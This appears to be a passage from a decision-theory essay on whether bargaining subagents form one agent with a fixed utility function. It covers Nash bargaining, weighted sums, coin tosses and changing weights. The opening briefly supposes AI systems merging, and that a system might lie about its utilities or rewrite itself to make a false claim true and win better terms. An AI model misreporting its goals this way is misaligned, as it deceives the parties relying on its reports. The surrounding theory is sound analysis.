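Dai concludes that a society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one. Minds that can't merge but can modify themselves could each adopt the combined utility function, and a trusted third party could check that they had. This process might not reach complete unity, because the last two groups would have no third party left to trust.

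Ngo points out that the procedure works only if each system has an explicit utility function to put into the average. If a system is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the builders don't know what to average. A system could also lie about its utilities to get better terms. For example, it might claim it gets very angry without cake, and then rewrite itself before the construction so that the claim is true. Dai replies that a sufficiently capable system could often work out the other's real goals from its history, but Ngo doubts this, because the other system would be just as capable of hiding them. Ngo also thinks few agents would hand so much power to one successor.

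### Two people and some cake

Ngo's main example against the weighted sum is a case where no weights make the merged agent prefer an even split. There are ten cakes to divide between Alice and Bob, who each care only about how much cake they get and value every cake as much as the last. If the merged agent gives one person's utility more weight, that person gets all ten. If the weights are equal, every division has the same total utility, so the merged agent is indifferent between them, and the smallest bribe could make it give everything to one person.

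On the plot, the frontier is a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The geometric fact still holds, since the even split maximizes the sum with equal weights, but so does every other point on the line. Worker and Rester didn't have this problem with their ten hours. Each additional hour was worth less to them than the one before, so their frontier was curved, and only one division maximized the sum for each pair of weights.

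The commenter who described the merger proposes a coin toss for flat stretches like this one. Alice and Bob toss a fair coin before building the merged agent. If it lands heads, they build the agent to maximize Alice's utility, and if tails, Bob's. Each can expect five cakes, the same as with the even split. Ngo objects that an expected-utility maximizer can't prefer a toss to both of its possible results, and that whoever loses will want to renege. The first objection is right about Alice and Bob as a pair. Like Ben, the traveller who preferred a toss to either city, they don't have a single utility function. But the agent they build after the toss has one from the moment it is switched on, and it never has to prefer a toss to anything.

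The builders can produce the pizza deal in the same way. A merged agent with equal weights for David and John would act as in the full deal, giving David a total of 96 and John 112. With a weight of 3/4 for David, it would rank anchovy above pepperoni, giving David 102 and John 100. If a random draw selects the equal-weights agent with probability 2/3 and the other agent otherwise, David gets 98 and John 108 on average, the same as in the randomized deal. Some flat stretches run smoothly into curves at both ends, and then no weights make either end point the only best choice. The builders have to get as close to the end points as they can, or give the agent a rule for breaking ties.

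Another commenter thinks Ngo overestimates how much Alice and Bob care about an even split. Suppose their budget buys ten cakes at the normal price, but each day a coin flip decides whose cakes are cheaper, and the whole budget would buy eleven of those. If they always split the budget evenly, Alice gets 5.5 cakes on her cheap days and 5 on the others, for an average of 5.25. An equal-weights agent spends the whole budget on whoever's cakes are cheaper, so Alice and Bob each average 5.5. If each cake is worth as much as the last, both should prefer the agent that ignores fairness.

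Ngo accepts the arithmetic but doubts that such an agent would last. The arrangement gives Alice and Bob a reason to misstate what their cakes cost, and Alice's friends could get her all the cake by selling it at a slight discount whenever she will eat it. These are good reasons to expect trouble when real people form such a coalition, but they don't refute the argument about the merged agent, which assumes that the subagents' utilities are known and that the subagents keep to the deal.

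### What the argument needs

The conclusion that the arbiter maximizes one fixed weighted sum depends on eight premises:

1. *Subagents with utility functions.* Each subagent obeys the VNM axioms, and its utility function doesn't change after the deal. A committee of people like Ada, who prefers in a circle, has nothing to add up.
2. *Shared probabilities.* The subagents agree on how likely each situation is, so that every policy is a single point on the plot.
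3. *A convex set of results.* The subagents can use lotteries, or the set is already convex without them.
4. *No waste.* Bargaining doesn't break down, and it ends on the frontier.
5. *One comprehensive deal.* The subagents choose a policy for every situation at the outset. Ngo thinks this is hopeless in practice, because nobody can foresee every situation, and would have them bargain over methods of making decisions instead.
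6. *Settled weights.* The weights stay the same once the subagents have signed, and if several results tie, the deal says how to choose among them.
7. *A neutral arbiter.* The arbiter adds no goal of its own to the sum.
8. *Complete enforcement.* The arbiter carries out the policy in every situation, including those in which a subagent would do better by breaking its word.

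## Which rule the arbiter uses: weighted sum or Nash bargaining

Any single deal on the Pareto frontier maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities, so the two rules can be told apart only by comparing deals from several menus. Under Nash bargaining, the weights may change from one menu to the next, and the composite agent can then violate Independence even though each deal is efficient.

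### Nash's rule and the weights it implies

Nash sets the disagreement point at zero for both bargainers, so their utilities measure what they gain over having no deal. He looks for a rule that picks one result from every convex menu and meets four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the rule never picks a result if another one is better for both.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping the two bargainers leaves the menu unchanged, both gain the same amount.
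- *Scale invariance*: multiplying one bargainer's utility by a positive number doesn't change the result.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA): if the rule picks a result from a large menu, it also picks that result from any smaller menu that still contains it.

IIA concerns removing options from a menu, while the VNM axiom of Independence concerns mixing lotteries. Despite the similar names, a rule can satisfy one and break the other.

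Only the rule that maximizes the product of the two gains meets all four conditions. To prove this, Nash rescales the utilities so that the result with the highest product is (1, 1). No result on the menu then has gains totaling more than 2, because moving slightly from (1, 1) towards such a result would raise the product above 1. The menu therefore fits inside a large symmetric square with one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the only possible choice from that square, so by IIA it must also be the choice from the original menu.

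The same proof gives the weights. In the original units, if the bargainers gain g₁ and g₂, every result on the menu satisfies

u₁/g₁ + u₂/g₂ ≤ 2,

and the Nash result reaches 2. It therefore maximizes a weighted sum in which each bargainer's weight is one divided by what that bargainer gains, so whoever gains less counts for more.

Nash's barter example shows how these weights change. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so a unit of Jack's utility counts as much as 2.4 units of Bill's. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, but Jack gets it because 2.4 is more than 2. If Jack had never owned the pen, which is worth 10 to Bill, the Nash rule would give each of them a gain of 4.5, with a lottery to decide who gets the whip. Their weights would then be equal, so Bill would keep the ball, even though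 its value to each of them is unchanged.

The Nash rule also depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal. An arbiter that gives Worker and Rester equal fixed weights divides their ten hours into five and five, whatever the disagreement point is. If Worker would get four useful hours without a deal and Rester would get one, the Nash rule gives Worker about 6.8 hours. We can find out which rule an arbiter uses by changing what happens if talks fail and seeing whether the division changes.

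### Tossing a coin for one item

Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, describes an arbitrator who must give a single indivisible item to one of two people. Suppose the item is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to either person makes the product of their gains 1 × 0 = 0. A fair coin toss gives each an expected gain of ½, so the product is ¼. The Nash rule therefore ranks the toss strictly above both of its results. No VNM agent can rank the options this way, for the same reason that no utility function fits Ben, the traveller who preferred a toss to either city.

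The example of the indivisible item goes back to Diamond (1967), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi. Diamond objected that a society that obeys Independence can care only about who ends up with the item, not whether both people had a chance of getting it.

Peitler sides with the axioms. He thinks the toss is attractive partly for reasons that the problem's assumptions exclude. People may like being treated evenly, in which case a public toss gives them an extra benefit that should be counted in their utilities. A toss is also the obvious way to break a tie, but a VNM agent can break ties however it likes. And a toss stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. To exclude these reasons, he asks us to imagine an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret.

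He also points out that the American Arbitration Association says its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. This is weak support, because one party to a legal dispute usually has the better claim, while the two people in the example have equal claims.

The secret toss is a good test of whether a composite agent has a utility function over results. If the subagents care only about the result, and the arbiter still insists on a toss that nobody will know about, the composite agent does not have one.

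### Garrabrant's couple

Scott Garrabrant accepts this conclusion and rejects Independence. In his example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta to Boston, and Bob prefers the reverse. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city. The following utilities fit this example, with a disagreement point of zero.

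| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 19.68 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

If California is unavailable, Boston beats Atlanta because its product of utilities is 6 and Atlanta's is 4. With an 80% chance of California, Atlanta becomes the better fallback. Alice's expected utility is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 and Bob's is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, which gives a product of 19.68. With Boston as the fallback, the product is only 2 × 8.6 = 17.2. Bob already gets so much expected utility from the chance of California that the product is higher when Alice gets her preferred city in the remaining cases.

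This breaks Independence, because mixing the same 80% chance of California into both options has reversed the couple's preference between them. If p is the chance of California, Atlanta's product minus Boston's is

(4 − 2p)(1 + 9p) − 2(3 + 7p) = 2(9p − 1)(1 − p),

so the preference reverses once p rises above 1/9.

The reversal occurs because the Nash rule calculates each person's expected utility before multiplying. An arbiter that multiplied first and then took the expected value would treat 4, 6 and 20 as the utilities of the three cities. It would prefer Boston as the fallback at any odds, by 17.2 to 16.8 in this case, and would satisfy all the VNM axioms.

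But it would sometimes choose an option that Alice and Bob both like less than another available one. Suppose Chicago is worth 2.4 to each of them. A lottery with a 1/4 chance of Atlanta and a 3/4 chance of Boston is worth 2.5 to each. The arbiter scores Chicago at 2.4 × 2.4 = 5.76 and the lottery at ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 6 = 5.5, so it sends them to Chicago. Harsanyi's theorem leads us to expect something like this, because the arbiter has a utility function that isn't a weighted sum.

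People usually defend Independence by arguing that anyone who breaks it can be exploited. Someone might let the couple choose between the two plans with fallbacks, and they would choose Atlanta as the fallback. If the job then fell through, the same person could offer to switch them to Boston for a penny. The couple would accept, as the first two rows of the table show, and so would pay a penny for Boston when they could have chosen it as the fallback for free.

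Garrabrant denies that the couple would pay. They are updateless, meaning they keep to the policy they would have chosen before learning what happened. Bob's preferences count for less in Atlanta because he did so well in the cases where the offer came. For the same reason, if the couple had never discussed a fallback and the offer vanished overnight, they would ask what they would have agreed to and move to Atlanta. *On The Independence Axiom* argues more generally that an agent can give up the axiom without becoming irrational or exploitable.

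This answers the charge of exploitation, but it makes the couple's choice depend on their past. If they had put the chance of an offer at 5%, they would have agreed on Boston. Two couples with identical tastes, both without a job in California, may settle in different cities because one couple once had better prospects. A couple also needs to decide which moment's odds to use, which is hard if they never discussed it.

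### One bargain or many

If Alice and Bob bargain only once, over complete policies, there is a way to describe them that keeps Independence. Under the Nash rule they agree on California if possible and Atlanta otherwise, with expected utilities of 2.4 and 8.2. The weights are one divided by each of these, so Alice's utility counts 8.2/2.4, or about 3.4, times as much as Bob's. With Bob's weight at 1, the cities are worth:

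California: 3.42 × 2 + 10 = 16.8

Atlanta: 3.42 × 4 + 1 = 14.7

Boston: 3.42 × 2 + 3 = 9.8

From then on the couple acts like any other agent that maximizes a weighted sum. They prefer Atlanta to Boston whether the chance of California is 80%, 5% or zero, so they turn down the offer to swap for a penny. The reversal in the table appears only when we compare two separate bargains, one made with California as a possibility and one made without it, and doesn't happen while either bargain is in force.

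Suppose Alice and Bob instead bargain afresh at each choice. They wait for the news about the job and then apply the Nash rule, using a weighted coin if needed. If the offer comes, they choose California with a 1/18 chance of Atlanta, a lottery worth 2.11 to Alice and 9.5 to Bob. If it doesn't, they choose Boston with a 1/4 chance of Atlanta, a lottery worth 2.5 to each. Before the news, Alice's expected utility is 0.8 × 2.11 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 2.19 and Bob's is 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 8.1.

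Both would do better with the single bargain, which gives them 2.4 and 8.2, because waiting leads to different weights in the two cases. Alice's utility counts 4.5 times as much as Bob's if the offer comes and the same as his if it doesn't. Each point Alice gains takes 4.5 from Bob when the offer comes but only one when it doesn't, so they should give up the small chance of Atlanta in the first case and choose Atlanta for certain in the second.

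This is a strong reason for a composite agent to bargain early and over everything. A partial deal doesn't solve the problem. If a job turns up in Texas that the policy didn't cover, and Alice and Bob bargain over it from scratch, they may settle on new weights.

Some readers of Garrabrant's example would preserve Independence by including the job offer in the outcome. "Atlanta when there was an offer" and "Atlanta when there wasn't" are then different outcomes, so the couple can have a utility function that follows Bob's wishes in one case and Alice's in the other. This new description has some basis, because the couple does respond to whether there was an offer.

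Including the offer in the outcome isn't enough, however, because the couple responds to the odds. When no offer comes, they choose Boston if the chance of one was 5% and Atlanta if it was 80%. The outcome would have to be "Atlanta after an 80% chance of California". The VNM axioms require an agent to rank every lottery over its outcomes, including one that yields this outcome for certain, and no such lottery can exist. A utility function that depends only on the offer can record what the couple agreed to at one set of odds, but at other odds they would have to bargain again to determine its values.

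### When a bargaining rule follows one ranking

Nash's rule fails Independence, but it ranks results consistently. *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences* (Peters and Wakker, 1991) treats a group's deals as evidence of its preferences, as economists do with a shopper's purchases. The paper considers rules that pick exactly one result from every convex menu. Such a rule satisfies IIA exactly when it always picks the best result according to some fixed relation between pairs of results.

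This relation may still contain cycles. With two bargainers, efficiency and IIA rule out cycles of up to three results but allow cycles of four. If the rule is also continuous, meaning that a small change in the menu changes the result only slightly, there are no cycles. Peters and Wakker prove that an efficient, continuous rule for two bargainers satisfies IIA exactly when it maximizes a function that assigns each result a number.

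With three or more bargainers, even a continuous rule that satisfies IIA can produce cyclic preferences. To guarantee a ranking, IIA must be replaced with the strong axiom of revealed preference, which forbids cycles of any length. A composite agent with two subagents therefore needs weaker assumptions to get a ranking than one with three or more.

These functions aren't VNM utility functions, because the theorem requires them to be strictly quasiconcave, which means that a mixture of two equally good results ranks above either one. The product of gains has this property, which is why the Nash rule favours coin tosses. If a rule always picks a single result and its choice varies continuously, it will rank some lotteries above every result they can lead to.

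*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps Nash's axioms of efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaces IIA with monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if the menu grows so that Bob could get more at each level of Alice's gain, and the most Alice could get stays the same, Bob mustn't end up with less. The resulting rule gives both bargainers the same fraction of the most each could get from the menu, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

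Nash's rule can break monotonicity. Suppose Alice and Bob can choose a plan worth 100 to her and nothing to him, one worth nothing to her and 100 to him, or one worth 75 to each. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both pick the third plan. If a new plan worth 100 to Alice and 70 to Bob becomes available, the Nash rule picks it and Bob loses 5, even though the new plan has only widened his opportunities. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks a lottery that gives each an expected value of about 77.

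The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). When Alice and Bob divide ten cakes, both this rule and the Nash rule give them five each. Now suppose Bob has room for only five cakes, so that any more are worthless to him. The Nash rule still gives them five each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each person the same fraction of the most they could get, and Bob's maximum has fallen from ten to five, so Alice now gets 6⅔ cakes and Bob 3⅓, two-thirds of the maximum for each. Both divisions were available in both cases, but the rule chose a different one each time. No ranking can put each division above the other, so a composite agent with this arbiter doesn't even have consistent preferences over results. It also prefers the coin toss for the indivisible item, as Peitler notes.

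The contrast still holds when the arbiter can't use lotteries and may declare several results equally good. Xu and Yoshihara (2011), in *Rationality and Solutions to Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, study efficient rules that leave every bargainer with some gain. Such a rule follows a single ranking exactly when it meets two conditions. First, any result it picks from a large menu must still be picked when the menu shrinks to that result and one other. Second, if it picks both results from a menu of two, it must pick both or neither from any larger menu that contains them. The Nash rule meets both conditions, but a refined version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule fails the first and so follows no ranking.

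### A sum that rescales with the menu

Peitler proposes the relative utilitarian rule, which respects scale invariance and never strictly prefers a coin toss to all of its possible results. The rule rescales each bargainer's utility so that the disagreement point is worth 0 and the best result on the menu is worth 1, then picks the option with the highest total. For the indivisible item, both allocations and every lottery between them have a total of 1, so the arbitrator may toss a coin but doesn't have to.

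He derives the rule from efficiency, scale invariance, weaker versions of symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and two requirements about lotteries. The first is that if the rule selects a result when lotteries aren't available, that result must still be among those it selects when they are. The second is that if the rule selects two results from a convex menu, it must also select every mixture of them.

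For two bargainers, the proof starts with a menu whose only efficient results are worth (1, x) and (x, 1). Symmetry requires the rule to pick both. Once lotteries are available, the rule must pick every result on the line between them, where the total is 1 + x. Any other rescaled menu fits under such a line and touches it where the menu's total is highest. By the weaker IIA, the rule must then pick the results at which the menu touches the line.

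The weaker IIA applies only if removing options leaves each bargainer's best result in place. When a best result changes, so do the weights. If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, Alice's best is 4 and Bob's is 3. Atlanta scores 4/4 + 1/3 = 1.33 and Boston scores 2/4 + 3/3 = 1.5, so the couple chooses Boston. If Denver is added, worth 0 to Alice and 10 to Bob, Atlanta scores 1.1, Denver 1 and Boston 0.8, so the couple switches to Atlanta even though the only change was adding a city they don't choose.

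Within each menu the rule maximizes a weighted sum, but no single ranking covers both menus. Peitler accepts this and requires only that the choice from each menu fit some VNM preference, which may differ between menus. He adds that the rescaling is unnecessary if the bargainers' utilities are in comparable units, such as what each would pay. One can then drop scale invariance and restore full IIA, which yields a plain sum with the same weights for every menu.

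An arbiter also has to learn the utilities, and Ngo worries that merging agents would lie about theirs. Peitler designs a game for an arbitrator who doesn't know them. Each bargainer proposes a result and claims how much it is worth to each of them, on the scale from 0 to 1. If the proposals disagree, the one with the higher total of claims goes to a vote. Anyone can reject it and instead take a gamble, in which the probability of getting their own favourite result equals the value claimed for them. If the value claimed for someone is too high, that person prefers the gamble and rejects the proposal. Under some assumptions about the available results, everyone in equilibrium proposes the same result, which has the highest total of rescaled utilities. The game requires that the bargainers know one another's utilities and that the arbitrator can make them accept the outcome of a gamble.

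### Pooling subagents that are probability distributions

A rule that multiplies can also be equivalent to a weighted sum. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. A linear pool takes a weighted average of the subagents' probabilities. A logarithmic pool raises each subagent's probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to 1. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, logarithmic pooling amounts to taking a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, with fixed weights.

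Lee, Kondor and Ngo ask when every subagent does better under the pool than under its own distribution. They prove that this can't happen with a linear pool, which works like picking one subagent at random and letting it decide. It also can't happen with a logarithmic pool when there are only two outcomes, but it sometimes can when there are three or more.

For example, suppose two subagents each give staying in a probability of 90%. One gives the cinema 8% and the gym 2%, and the other reverses those two figures. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool raises staying in to 91.8% and gives the cinema and the gym 4.1% each. Each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360. The linear pool leaves staying in at 90% and gives the cinema and the gym 5% each, and each subagent's expected utility falls to −0.417.

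The gain comes from doing more often what both subagents already favoured, and it depends on treating the outcomes a subagent assigns high probability as the ones it wants. It isn't guaranteed, because some groups of subagents can't all gain, no matter how they are weighted. A fixed weighted sum can leave a subagent worse off than at the disagreement point, which the Nash rule never does.

An arbiter that always took the outcome with the highest pooled score would maximize a weighted sum of scores. The composite agents in this model instead draw outcomes at random from the pool. The agent in the example goes to the cinema about 4% of the time, although staying in scores far higher. An expected-utility maximizer would never do that, so having a weighted sum of scores doesn't make an agent one unless it always picks the highest-scoring outcome.

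### Where the rules fall on the five levels

For each rule, the table applies the earlier levels to an arbiter that follows the rule without error. It describes results by what each subagent gets. In the first five rows, the arbiter applies its rule separately to each new menu.

| Rule | What the arbiter does | Levels that its choices fit |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | adds expected utilities with fixed weights | 1–4 |
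| Expected product | multiplies gains, then takes the expected value | 1–3 |
| Nash | takes expected gains, then multiplies | 1–2, with a fixed disagreement point |
| Relative utilitarian | adds utilities rescaled to the menu | 1–4 within a menu, 1 across menus |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | gives equal fractions of the best possible gains | 1 |
| Any efficient rule, used once | bargains over complete policies and keeps the weights | 1–4 afterwards, with a rule for ties |

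The table leaves out level 5, which depends on what happens inside the arbiter. An arbiter could store the product of expected gains as its goal, pursue it for years and still violate Independence.

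## Whether the weights stay fixed over time

Even under a perfectly enforced deal, the weights may change over time. If the subagents disagree about what is likely to happen, or if some are more patient than others, they can all gain by agreeing in advance that the weights will change. A change of weights therefore doesn't by itself show that the composite agent lacks a single utility function.

### A bet on the weather

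Suppose Worker and Rester will divide ten hours on Sunday, after seeing whether it rains on Saturday. Neither cares about rain, and each still values x hours at ln x. But Worker puts the chance of rain at 0.8 and Rester puts it at 0.4. An arbiter with equal fixed weights gives them five hours each whether or not it rains.

Both would prefer a deal in which each bets on the weather it thinks more likely. If it rains, Worker gets 6⅔ hours and Rester gets 3⅓. If it stays dry, Worker gets 2½ and Rester gets 7½. By its own forecast, Worker expects a utility of 0.8 ln 6.67 + 0.2 ln 2.5 = 1.70, equivalent to 5.5 hours for certain. Rester, by its own forecast, expects 0.4 ln 3.33 + 0.6 ln 7.5 = 1.69, equivalent to 5.4 hours for certain.

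Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out how far such bets should go. The subagents choose a policy before they observe anything. As the geometry of the frontier showed, any efficient policy maximizes a weighted sum of what the subagents expect,

w₁E₁(U₁) + w₂E₂(U₂),

but here each expectation uses that subagent's own probabilities. We can split each expectation into a part for rain and a part for a dry day. What the arbiter does after rain affects only the parts for rain, so the best action after rain is the one that maximizes

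w₁P₁(rain) × E₁(U₁ given rain) + w₂P₂(rain) × E₂(U₂ given rain).

After any observation, each subagent's weight is its starting weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to that observation. With equal starting weights, rain leaves Worker with 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Rester with 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, a ratio of 2 to 1. A dry day leaves them with 0.1 and 0.3, a ratio of 1 to 3. These ratios produce the division of hours above.

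For a long series of observations, the rule uses the probability that each subagent gave to the whole series, given the composite agent's actions so far. The weights can then change greatly. Suppose the bet runs for thirty days, and Worker and Rester treat the days as independent and never revise their forecasts. The ratio ends at about 23,000 to 1 in Worker's favour if it rains on 24 days, as Worker expects, and at about 95,000 to 1 in Rester's favour if it rains on 12, as Rester expects. Both sign willingly, because each expects the other to lose nearly all influence. Critch and Russell add that the loser must still be willing to uphold the contract once the bets are settled, which perfect enforcement guarantees.

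### What fixed weights would cost

Critch and Russell use the example of a cake to show that no fixed weights can reproduce a deal like this. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. A robot will look at the cake and then divide it. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

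A robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake gives all of it to Bob if Alice's weight is below 1/3, splits it if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives all of it to Alice if her weight is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could let the colour break the tie, but one of the two people still can't expect more than 20.

Harsanyi's theorem supports giving the robot fixed weights only if the subagents agree on the probabilities, because the theorem has everyone rank the same lotteries. When they agree, the probabilities cancel out of the ratio of weights, and Critch and Russell recover Harsanyi's fixed weights as a special case. When they disagree, a fixed-weight arbiter passes up something that all the subagents want. Avoiding this kind of waste was John and David's reason to move towards a single utility function over pizzas, but here it is a reason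 for the subagents to move away from fixed weights.

Whether anything is wasted depends on whose forecast we use. If the true chance of rain is 0.6, halfway between the two forecasts, the deal is worth about 4.5 guaranteed hours to Worker and 4.6 to Rester, so both would do better with five guaranteed hours. An arbiter that knew this could keep its weights fixed and serve both better. But neither would choose such an arbiter beforehand, because each trusts its own forecast.

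The theorem also assumes that Worker and Rester know each other's forecasts and still disagree. If Worker suspects that Rester has read a weather report, Worker should revise its forecast before betting. Critch leaves open how subagents should trade such information, and how to stop them from misreporting their beliefs to get better terms. Lasting disagreement seems easier to imagine between two companies than between two parts of one mind, because the parts share most of their observations and memories.

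### One agent that doesn't know which world it is in

One can reasonably argue that the composite agent has not changed its goal. The sum w₁E₁(U₁) + w₂E₂(U₂) was fixed when the subagents signed, and the arbiter carries out the policy that maximizes it. The weights seem to change only because, once it has rained, the terms for a dry day no longer matter.

Critch and Russell's proof goes further and turns this sum into the expected utility of a single agent. Imagine that a coin, loaded according to the starting weights, has picked one of two worlds. In Worker's world the chance of rain is 0.8 and only Worker's utility counts. In Rester's world the chance is 0.4 and only Rester's utility counts. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so it starts by giving each a probability of one half. After rain, Bayes' rule puts the probability of Worker's world at

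(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3.

The best policy for this agent is also an efficient policy for Worker and Rester. For this agent, the apparent change of weights is an ordinary change of belief, and the utility function stays the same.

Critch acknowledges a drawback of this reading. The variable that specifies which world the agent is in is "merely a fiction", and it links the weather to a claim about whose wishes matter. Neither Worker nor Rester believes in this link. Critch suggests that a person who updated this way might feel they were finding the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

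The arbiter's choices fit more of the five levels under some definitions of an outcome than others. After rain, the arbiter chooses 6⅔ hours for Worker and 3⅓ for Rester. After a dry day, it chooses 2½ for Worker and 7½ for Rester. If an outcome is just a division of hours, no single ranking explains both choices, so the arbiter fails level 2. If an outcome also includes the weather, a utility function can fit the choices, which is level 3. But the function's values depend on the forecasts that Worker and Rester held when they signed, and it can't be a fixed weighted sum of their utilities because neither of them cares about rain, so the arbiter fails level 4.

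Adding the hidden world to the outcome gives a utility function that doesn't depend on the forecasts. But the outcomes then include things like "ten hours for Rester in Worker's world", which no experiment could produce or confirm. The same difficulty arose with "Atlanta after an 80% chance of California" in the example of the couple who might move. An engineer could build an arbiter that stores a probability for each world and acts on it, and that arbiter might well meet level 5. But an outsider who sees only the arbiter's choices has no reason to prefer this explanation to the one in which two subagents made a bet.

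The weights stop changing once Worker and Rester agree about everything they have yet to observe. From then on, the arbiter fits level 4, with whatever weights the bets have produced.

### When one subagent is more patient

Subagents who agree on every probability may still differ in patience. A discount factor is the number by which an agent multiplies a benefit for each day it has to wait. Suppose Saver has a discount factor of 0.9 and Spender has one of 0.5, and an arbiter gives them equal weights. They can have a small treat, worth 10 to each of them, or a large one, worth 14 to each.

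| Treat | Worth to Saver now | Worth to Spender now | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 today | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 tomorrow | 12.6 | 7 | 9.8 |
| 10 tomorrow | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| 14 in two days | 11.34 | 3.5 | 7.42 |

The arbiter takes 10 today over 14 tomorrow, but prefers 14 in two days to 10 tomorrow. The next morning it will face the first choice again, and if it applies equal weights afresh, it will take the 10, against its plan. Neither subagent would change its mind like this, because Saver always waits for the larger treat and Spender never does.

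This happens because Spender's interest in the future fades quickly. One day's delay multiplies the average by 0.7. The second day multiplies it by 0.53/0.7, or about 0.76, and the factor for each further day rises towards Saver's 0.9. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) proves that whenever an arbiter adds up the utilities of subagents who differ only in patience, the sum is present-biased, meaning that the arbiter is more impatient about choices close at hand than about the same choices further off. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum gives a benefit t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, a formula economists often use to describe people who put off saving or exercise. A person who discounts hyperbolically might therefore contain many subagents who each discount at a constant rate.

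### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

They also prove a broader result in the journal version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015). If the members of a group differ in patience, every efficient way of combining their utility functions is either time-inconsistent or dictatorial, meaning it follows only one member's preferences. In an earlier abstract, *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv conclude that a decision maker with several "personalities" must also be time-inconsistent.

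The arbiter could try to avoid the theorem by using one constant discount factor, such as the average of 0.7. Suppose someone then offers to change a stream of treats by adding 47 today, removing 140 tomorrow and adding 100 the day after. The changes are worth:

Saver: 47 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100 = +2

Spender: 47 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = +2

Arbiter: 47 − 0.7 × 140 + 0.49 × 100 = −2

Both subagents want the change and the arbiter refuses it, so the arbiter isn't efficient. Saver accepts because so much arrives on the third day, and Spender accepts because of what arrives today. Jackson and Yariv construct such an offer for any discount factor between the subagents' own. A discount factor higher or lower than all of theirs is even easier to rule out, because it makes the arbiter more patient or more impatient than every subagent. The arbiter must therefore adopt one subagent's discount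 factor, and a similar argument shows that it must adopt that subagent's utility function as well.

Voting doesn't solve the problem. Jackson and Yariv show that majority voting among people who differ in patience produces cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), unless a majority have the same discount factor or the options are severely restricted.

### Keeping to the first plan

The obvious remedy is for the arbiter to commit on Monday to the plan that looks best on Monday. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, show that this works, and that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency excludes it. They separate three properties:

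- *Time consistency*: a plan that is best today will still be best tomorrow.
- *Time invariance*: preferences about the future, counted in days from now, are the same every day.
- *Stationarity*: delaying two options by the same amount doesn't change which of them is better, judged today.

Any two of these imply the third. An arbiter that gives weight to both Saver and Spender can't have stationary preferences, as the table shows, so it must give up at least one of the other two. Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance and conclude that the group will be inconsistent. Millner and Heal give up time invariance instead and prove that only one schedule of weights then keeps the arbiter consistent: after t days, each subagent's weight must be proportional to its starting weight times its discount factor raised to the power t.

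On Tuesday, therefore, Saver's weight is to Spender's as 0.9 is to 0.5, or 9 to 5. The arbiter compares 10 now with 14 the next day, which is worth

(9 × 12.6 + 5 × 7) / 14 = 10.6,

and it waits, as it planned to on Monday. An arbiter that returned to equal weights on Tuesday would get 9.8 and take the 10. So the weights that keep to the plan appear to move, while weights that look the same every morning lead the arbiter to break it. Millner and Heal show that we can also describe the consistent arbiter without any movement. It maximizes a sum with constant weights, in which each subagent's utility covers its whole life and discounts everything back to the first day.

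If outcomes include their dates, as in "14 on Wednesday", the committed arbiter fits levels 1 to 4 from the day of the deal. The arbiter that resets its weights fails level 2, because on Monday it prefers 14 on Wednesday to 10 on Tuesday, but on Tuesday its preference reverses. Like Ada, it will therefore pay to make a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start.

The remedy depends on knowing when the deal began. A household can date its deal from a wedding, but it is hard to say when a deal between the parts of a mind began. The arbiter also has to track the date, because the right answer to the same choice may change from week to week. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states a similar result for learning systems in its title. A non-Markovian reward depends on the system's history as well as its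 present state.

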